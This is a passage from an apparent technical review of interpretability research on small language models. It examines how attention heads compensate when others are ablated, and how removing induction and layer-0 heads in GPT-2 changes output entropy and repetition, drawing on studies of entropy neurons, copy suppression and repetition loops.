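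They found the same pattern in four larger models, where 68 of 81 later units had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 responded in the same direction as the signal. In these models, a curve with a quadratic term predicted responses at the new doses considerably better than a straight line did, though the curvature was small. The evidence therefore supports a gradual response more firmly than an exactly linear one. It also comes from averages over many prompts, which could conceal the large differences between individual tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed.

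Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads as a group already favoured the right name in the intact model, and that their response increased as more name movers were removed. This is also evidence against a switch that turns the backups on only after removal. They are better described as heads that contribute weakly at first and more when the signal falls.

That same result is a problem for part of Ahmad and colleagues' interpretation. They describe compensation as the release of existing opposition. This fits L10H7 and many of the units in their larger models, which worked against the right answer until the signal weakened. But a negative slope alone doesn't show opposition, as the weak helper in the table illustrates. The law describes how the backup name movers' contribution changes, but it doesn't show that they opposed the right name before.

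The dose account also explains why different ablations can produce different amounts of compensation. Suppose a component outputs 5 on one prompt and 3 on its partner, so the midpoint is 4. Replacing the output with a mean of 4 gives a dose of 0 on both prompts. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −4 on the first prompt, far beyond the opposite signal, and +4 on the second, which exaggerates the normal signal. The law does not hold at doses this large. At a dose of −7, the response was off the line for eight of the ten GPT-2 heads, and for four of those it was already off the line at −3.

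L11H10 shows why the law might fail for early heads. Its response first fell and then rose as the dose changed, apparently because much of the name movers' influence reached it through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues also held L10H7 fixed, L11H10's response became nearly linear. One intermediate head was thus enough to make the response nonlinear, and an early head influences the output through many intermediate heads and MLPs. Ahmad and colleagues varied only signals in the middle or late layers of their models.

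### Iterative inference

None of these mechanisms explains why a model would have several heads able to do the same job. Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible reason, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer tends to reduce the draft's remaining error. If several heads can copy a name, the first one to do so leaves less error for the others to correct. When that head is removed, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

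When they added three times the output of L21H1, a head in GPT-2 medium, back to its input, the head's direct effect became smaller. They also gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying the name. On general text, the backups sometimes copy names even when no heads have been removed. These results suggest that name movers and backups can do the same task, and that the later heads do less when the earlier ones have already done it.

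The hypothesis is compatible with a proportional response, since a head that corrects the remaining error should do more as that error grows. It fits less easily with the simplest account of how heads would coordinate, in which a name mover writes a "task done" signal that the backups read directly. Gupta and colleagues removed that direct input in Pythia, and the backups didn't compensate.

Gupta and colleagues also found that in the four smallest of six Pythia models, the right name's lead over the other name peaked before the last layer and then fell, which could mean that later layers were correcting an overshoot. In the two largest models, however, the lead grew until the end. The peak also disappeared in the smaller models when Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens. These results are weak evidence for iterative inference in general.

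Rushing and Nanda themselves call the hypothesis speculative and point to circuits that it doesn't describe well. The name task needs a sequence of different steps, and the S-inhibition heads have a specialised role that heads in other layers don't easily perform. Rushing and Nanda also have the impression that previous-token and induction heads aren't repaired, which counts against the hypothesis.

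Layer order further limits this kind of repair for early heads. To make up for losing L4H11, a later component would have to record the previous token before the induction heads use it. Three of the four induction heads in the name circuit are in layer 5, and only the layer-4 MLP runs between L4H11 and those heads. The MLP can't read from other positions, so it could strengthen a record that L2H2 had already written, but it couldn't find the previous token itself. A head in layer 5 could attend to the previous token again, but L6H9 is the only one of the four induction heads that runs late enough to use the result.

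## Why do entropy and repetition change when heads are removed?

An independent researcher found that removing six induction heads from GPT-2 small made its generated text more repetitive, while removing many heads slightly raised its uncertainty about the next token. Some heads in layer 0 had unusually large effects on both measures. Repetition and uncertainty can rise together because repetition depends mostly on which token ranks first, while uncertainty depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. The results may still seem odd, because removing heads that copy earlier text might be expected to reduce repetition, and a model stuck in a loop is usually very sure of the next token.

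### Measuring uncertainty and repetition

Output entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, its output entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

The entropy of GPT-2's next-token distribution is 0 nats when one token has all the probability, and $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats when every token has the same probability. Unlike the loss, entropy doesn't depend on which token is correct, so a model that gives a wrong token 99% probability has low entropy and a high loss.

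Each head's attention pattern also has an entropy. For a head with attention weights $A_{ij}$ at position $i$, it is

$$H_i^{\text{att}} = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Its maximum grows with the number of visible positions, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of that number.

Attention entropy is a poor predictor of output entropy. An induction head's attention entropy can be close to zero both when it attends to a match and when it finds none and attends to the start of the text, but it supports a confident prediction only when it finds a match. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that attention entropy rose during generation in every model it tested, while output entropy rose in some and fell in others, including a DeepSeek model where it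 fell from 0.528 to 0.002.

The local repetition rate (LRR) measures how many generated tokens already occurred within a short preceding window. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ and a window of $N$ tokens, one way to write it is

$$\mathrm{LRR}_N = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\,w_i \in \{w_{i-N}, \dots, w_{i-1}\}\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the token is in the window and 0 otherwise. In the GPT-2 experiment, the researcher counted repeated tokens with a window of 20 and averaged over several window sizes.

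Text can have a high LRR without being stuck in a loop. "The cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug" has 13 tokens, four of which are repeats, so its LRR is 31%. (GPT-2 treats "The" and "the" as different tokens.) LRR can also miss real loops. With a window of 20, a loop of 25 different tokens would score zero. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that loops averaged about 25 tokens in the two larger Pythia models they studied.

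### The experiment on GPT-2 small

The experiment began with the prompt "The capital of India is". GPT-2's top prediction was "home", but after the researcher ablated the induction heads, it became "India". Other outputs also looked more repetitive, so the researcher compared removing the six strongest induction heads with removing other heads chosen at random. The researcher then removed heads one at a time.

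| Heads removed | Change in LRR | Change in output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Six strongest induction heads | +0.3065 | – |
| Random other heads | −0.0170 | – |
| Many heads together | – | Slight rise |
| One head at a time | Not significant for most heads | Marked fall |
| Some layer-0 heads, one at a time | Unusually large | Unusually large |

Repetition increased most when about four induction heads were removed, and the increase shrank as more were removed. The researcher suggests that further removals made the text too random to contain any patterns, including repetition. GPT-2 medium showed a smaller but significant increase. Prompts that produced repetitive text before the ablation also tended to do so afterwards, and the type of prompt made no significant difference.

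The size of the effect depends on how the researcher scaled LRR. If LRR is a share of tokens, as in the formula above, a rise of 0.3065 means about 31 more repeated tokens in every 100. If it is a count per window of 20 tokens, the same rise means only about 1.5 more.

The researcher then restored the removed heads' original outputs, which reversed 96.5% of the change in LRR, and concluded that the induction heads were responsible for it. A high recovery was almost guaranteed, because if the ablation changes only six heads, undoing it restores the intact model and should reverse 100% of the change. The test confirms that the ablation caused the change, but doesn't show that the loss of induction was the reason. A more informative test would leave the six heads out and restore one later component at a time, to find which of them the change in LRR depends on.

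The comparison with random heads is stronger evidence, but it has a weakness if the researcher drew those heads from the whole model. Six random heads would include at least one from layer 0 about 43% of the time. Since some layer-0 heads have large effects, the average of −0.0170 could result from big increases in some sets partly canceling big decreases in others. Random heads from the same layers as the induction heads would be a better control.

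The ablation method could matter even more. When Balogh removed four induction heads, zero ablation did far more damage than mean ablation. The researcher's summary doesn't specify a method. If it was zero ablation, the extra repetition might come from general damage rather than the loss of induction. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help settle this.

### Did the layer-0 heads break later circuits?

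The researcher attributes the large effects of removing some layer-0 heads partly to the breakdown of later circuits. This is plausible, since induction heads depend on information from earlier layers, but the experiment didn't test it. Removing most induction heads one at a time didn't significantly change LRR, so if removing a layer-0 head changes LRR by breaking induction, it probably disrupts several induction heads at once.

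Another possible explanation is damage to the layer-0 MLP, which could affect almost every later component, including those unrelated to induction.

One could separate these explanations by removing the layer-0 head while fixing the induction heads' outputs at their values from the intact run. If entropy and the ranking of repeated tokens returned to normal, the failure of induction would explain the effect. If they didn't, removing the head must also affect them in some other way.

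Such a test must run both models on the same fixed text. Once the ablated model generates a different token, the two models are reading different texts, and any later difference in entropy reflects both the ablation and the new text. Average entropy over a generated passage is also hard to interpret because entropy usually falls once the model is repeating itself.

### How can entropy and repetition rise together?

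The researcher attributes the combination of higher entropy and more repetition to computational factors rather than to a mechanism in the model. But a small change in three probabilities can produce both:

| | New token | Repeated token | Third token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Heads removed | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.10 |

Entropy is higher after the removal, but the repeated token now ranks first. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, switches from the new token to the repeated one. When tokens are sampled according to their probabilities, the chance of a repeat rises only from 30% to 36%. The same ablation can therefore change LRR much more under greedy decoding than under sampling.

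Greater uncertainty may increase repetition by making the model favour common words. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that when Pythia-410M is less certain, its predictions tend to be closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, an ablation that makes it less certain would also make it favour words such as "the" and "of". These words are likely to have occurred within the last 20 tokens, so LRR would rise even if the model copied nothing.

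Uncertainty may also help start a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found unusually many high-entropy tokens around the point where repetition began in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the model attended unusually strongly to earlier copies of these tokens. Once the loop is under way, entropy can fall sharply, so the relationship between entropy and repetition can change within a single text.

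### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP, called entropy neurons, raise or lower output entropy without much effect on how tokens rank by probability. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons write large vectors in about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions. The unembedding matrix maps those few directions to nearly zero, so the vectors add little to any logit directly. But they increase the stream's norm, so the final LayerNorm divides the whole stream by a larger number.

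Let $x$ be the rest of the stream, and suppose a neuron adds a vector $v$ at right angles to it. Leaving out the small direct effect of $v$, the logits shrink by the factor

$$\frac{S}{S'} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lVert v \rVert^2 / \lVert x \rVert^2}}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the LayerNorm scales before and after the addition. If $v$ is about 1.7 times as long as $x$, the scale doubles and every logit halves:

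| Logits | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |

Token A still ranks first, so greedy decoding chooses the same token. Entropy neurons could therefore explain a change in output entropy, but by themselves they would hardly change LRR under greedy decoding. With sampling, weaker entropy neurons would sharpen the distribution, making the top token more likely whether or not it is a repeat.

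To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons and measured the effect on the loss twice, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it fixed. For entropy neurons, the change in scale accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium and likewise found a much larger effect on entropy than on the loss.

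The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 in layer 11, seems to hedge against confident mistakes. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It also responds strongly to repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. Output entropy fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on natural text with repeated six-token phrases.

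Induction heads help activate this neuron. Stolfo and colleagues disabled heads by forcing them to attend only to the start of the text, and used heads from layers 5 and 6 that don't perform induction as controls. Disabling L5H1 lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, while disabling L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference. Disabling all three brought the activation close to its level on the first copy of the text.

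This could explain why removing one head and removing many can move entropy in opposite directions. If only L5H1 is removed, the neuron is less active, but the other induction heads can still make a confident prediction, so entropy may fall. If all the main induction heads are removed, the model also loses that prediction, and entropy may rise. The GPT-2 experiment didn't measure these neurons. The explanation also applies only once the text contains something to repeat, and it wouldn't explain a fall in entropy after removing heads unrelated to induction.

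Larger models show evidence of the same two effects. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads while models answered questions about a passage, using examples that the models had answered correctly and where these heads were especially active. Output entropy rose more than it did after ablating five random heads, even though the entropy neurons became less active. Ablating the entropy neurons lowered entropy. In these models, losing the induction heads' support for the right answer evidently raised entropy more than losing their signal to the entropy neurons lowered it.

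Early heads may affect the entropy neurons too. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced L5H1's output with its average output during repetition, neuron 2378's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general signal of repetition rather than to the identity of the repeated token. But adding the induction heads' average signal to text without repetition didn't activate it much. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later layers may also require a signal from duplicate-token heads, though they didn't ablate those heads to check. If later layers do require it, removing L0H1 could make the neuron less active even with the induction heads intact.

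### When copy suppression fails

Copy suppression affects repetition more directly because it changes the ranking of tokens. Without the copy-suppression head L10H7, GPT-2 small continues "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war".

McDougall and colleagues give similar examples from web text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", L10H7 suppresses a second "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely. After a phrase about stopping "cocaine and", it suppresses a second "cocaine" in favour of "alcohol". The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. About 80% of the samples were copy suppression. Most of the head's effect on the loss was direct, rather than through later components.

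A missing layer-0 head could disrupt this process through the first MLP. McDougall and colleagues showed that L10H7's weights match a predicted word with its earlier occurrence, using the layer-0 MLP's output to represent the earlier word. If removing a layer-0 head changes that output enough, L10H7 may not attend to the earlier "love", and the model may repeat it. Unlike the entropy neurons' effect, this would raise LRR under greedy decoding. McDougall and colleagues didn't remove early heads, so there is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

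The "India" example also looks like a failure of copy suppression, since the new top prediction is a word from the prompt. It is less clear why removing induction heads would cause this, but the method used to select the heads might be part of the reason. On repeated random tokens, some copy-suppression heads attend to the same token as induction heads but lower its logit. Olsson and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. Selecting heads by attention alone doesn't separate the two kinds. If the six removed heads included an anti-induction head, removing it could have increased repetition directly. The three heads that score highest by attention, L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9, are ordinary induction heads, so any anti-induction head would be among the other three.

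### Repetition neurons

Repetition neurons become more active when a model repeats itself, and can encourage it to continue. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for them in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model. For each neuron $n$, they calculated

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

where $a_n$ is its average activation over the 30 tokens before repetition begins and $\bar{a}_n$ is the average over the 30 tokens after. They averaged over 1,000 generated texts and selected the neurons with the largest differences. These were most common in the last layer, with another concentration in the middle layers.

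Setting the neurons to zero at the onset of repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or up to 35% with the best settings. Adding 1.0 to their activations in other texts caused repetition. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying, not just make common words more likely. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found features in Qwen3-8B that also become more active during endless repetition. Amplifying these features caused repetition, and suppressing them reduced it.

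It is uncertain whether early heads activate repetition neurons. In the early layers of the Pythia and LLaMA models, Hiraoka and Inui found some repetition neurons in the same layers as heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, as duplicate-token heads do in GPT-2, but this doesn't show that one activates the other. If duplicate-token heads do activate repetition neurons, removing them should make the text less repetitive, whereas the text became more repetitive when the researcher removed induction heads from GPT-2 small.

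Removing a head might cause repetition through general damage to the model. Hiraoka and Inui found that activating random neurons made many texts repetitive, though fewer than activating repetition neurons did, and they suggest that unstable hidden states contribute to repetition. Removing a layer-0 head can disturb the hidden states of every later layer, so the model might start repeating itself even if the head had no specific role in handling repeated text.

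### Why do other studies find that induction heads cause repetition?

Several studies in 2025 found that induction heads promote repetition. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) collected 100 texts in which LLaMA-3.1-8B had started to repeat itself under greedy decoding. They removed induction heads at the point where the repetition began. Removing the top 3%, or 31 of 1,024 heads, sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. Removing random heads also reduced the number somewhat, and removing more induction heads brought some of the repetition back.

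Removing a similar share of heads had the opposite effect in GPT-2 small, where repetition increased most when about four of the 144 heads (2.8%) were removed. The starting texts may explain much of the difference. All 100 LLaMA texts were repetitive without the intervention, so removing heads could not increase the number of repetitive texts. Any disruption to the model could break a loop, which may be why removing random heads had an effect. The GPT-2 experiment started from ordinary prompts, so damage could also create new repetition. Repetition returned when LLaMA lost more heads, which suggests that severe damage can encourage repetition there too.

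Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, studied a different kind of repetition, which they call the repetition curse. They told instruction-tuned models to repeat a word between 2 and 512 times. At high counts, the models often continued far beyond the requested number, sometimes until they ran out of space. In Qwen2.5-7B, the induction heads' share of the total influence on the output rose sharply during these runs, and output entropy fell five to six times as fast as in normal generation.

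In the proposed explanation, the heads' dominance lowers entropy, which in turn makes the heads more dominant. The mathematical version of this claim is too strong. It implies that entropy falls by at least a fixed amount at every step while the heads dominate, which can't continue for long because entropy can't go below zero.

The intervention by Wang, Yin and colleagues is better evidence. They divided the induction heads' outputs at step $t$ by $\log(t+2)$, so that the heads had less influence as the text grew longer. This stopped the runaway repetition, but halving the outputs didn't. However, the model may not have followed the instruction any better. The paper says that the model accurately followed requests for up to 512 repetitions, but its comparison of scaling methods gives a figure of only 118.9 for a request of 512, so the method may have made the model stop too soon.

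Mahaut and Franzon offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They fed Pythia-1.4B the beginnings of 16,000 ordinary sentences and used greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. They then gave the model each looping phrase twice, without the original sentence, so that it produced the same loop by copying an obvious pattern.

The output was the same in both cases, but the model's internal behaviour differed. After ordinary text, entropy was low from the start of the loop, and many heads each contributed a little to the loop. When the phrase was given twice, entropy started higher and dropped quickly after the second cycle. A few heads supported the loop strongly, while several others favoured tokens that would end it. Some heads were active in both cases, but after ordinary text they peaked only once the phrase had occurred twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that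 after ordinary text, one process produces the first few repetitions, which then trigger copying. They measured the heads' contributions without removing any, so their results don't show which heads are necessary.

On this account, induction heads may help prevent repetition before a loop begins by bringing in specific information from the context, which helps the model avoid common or recently used words. Once a phrase has occurred twice, they help the model copy it again. Removing them could therefore make loops more likely to start but less likely to continue.

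| Study | Model | Starting text | When the intervention starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 experiment | GPT-2 small | Ordinary prompts | Before any loop | More repeated tokens |
| Doan and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Texts already repeating under greedy decoding | At the onset of repetition | Fewer repetitive texts, with a rebound after more removals |
| Wang, Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Requests to repeat a word | During generation, with growing strength | Repetition stops sooner |
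| Mahaut and Franzon | Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary sentences, or a phrase given twice | No intervention on heads | Different heads support the same loop |

The studies also measure different kinds of repetition. LRR counts any token that occurs again within the window, while Doan and colleagues look for long sequences that recur at regular intervals. A rise in LRR is therefore compatible with the loss of ordered recall that Mistry and colleagues found in their own GPT-2 models. A model that can no longer copy a sentence word for word may still use "the" or "India" too often.

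Decoding and training also affect repetition. Mahaut and Franzon sampled from only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. With $p$ below 0.5, nearly all the texts still contained repetition, though the repeated phrases often changed. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models but far more in reasoning models. In summarizing the GPT-2 experiment, the researcher didn't specify whether it used greedy decoding or sampling, or how many prompts it tested.

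Results from one model family may not apply to another, even if the models have similar sizes and training data. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave each model two random tokens and repeatedly added its most probable next token, using only the latest two tokens as context each time. From 96 random starts, Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token 43% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, although both were trained on the same collection of text. Adding nine tokens of context can also change this measure across most of its range, so short prompts like those in the GPT-2 experiment could strongly influence the result.

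A researcher could test the effect of timing in GPT-2 small alone by removing the same six heads from some runs before any phrase has repeated, and from others after a phrase has occurred twice. If timing explains the disagreement, repetition should rise in the first group and fall in the second.
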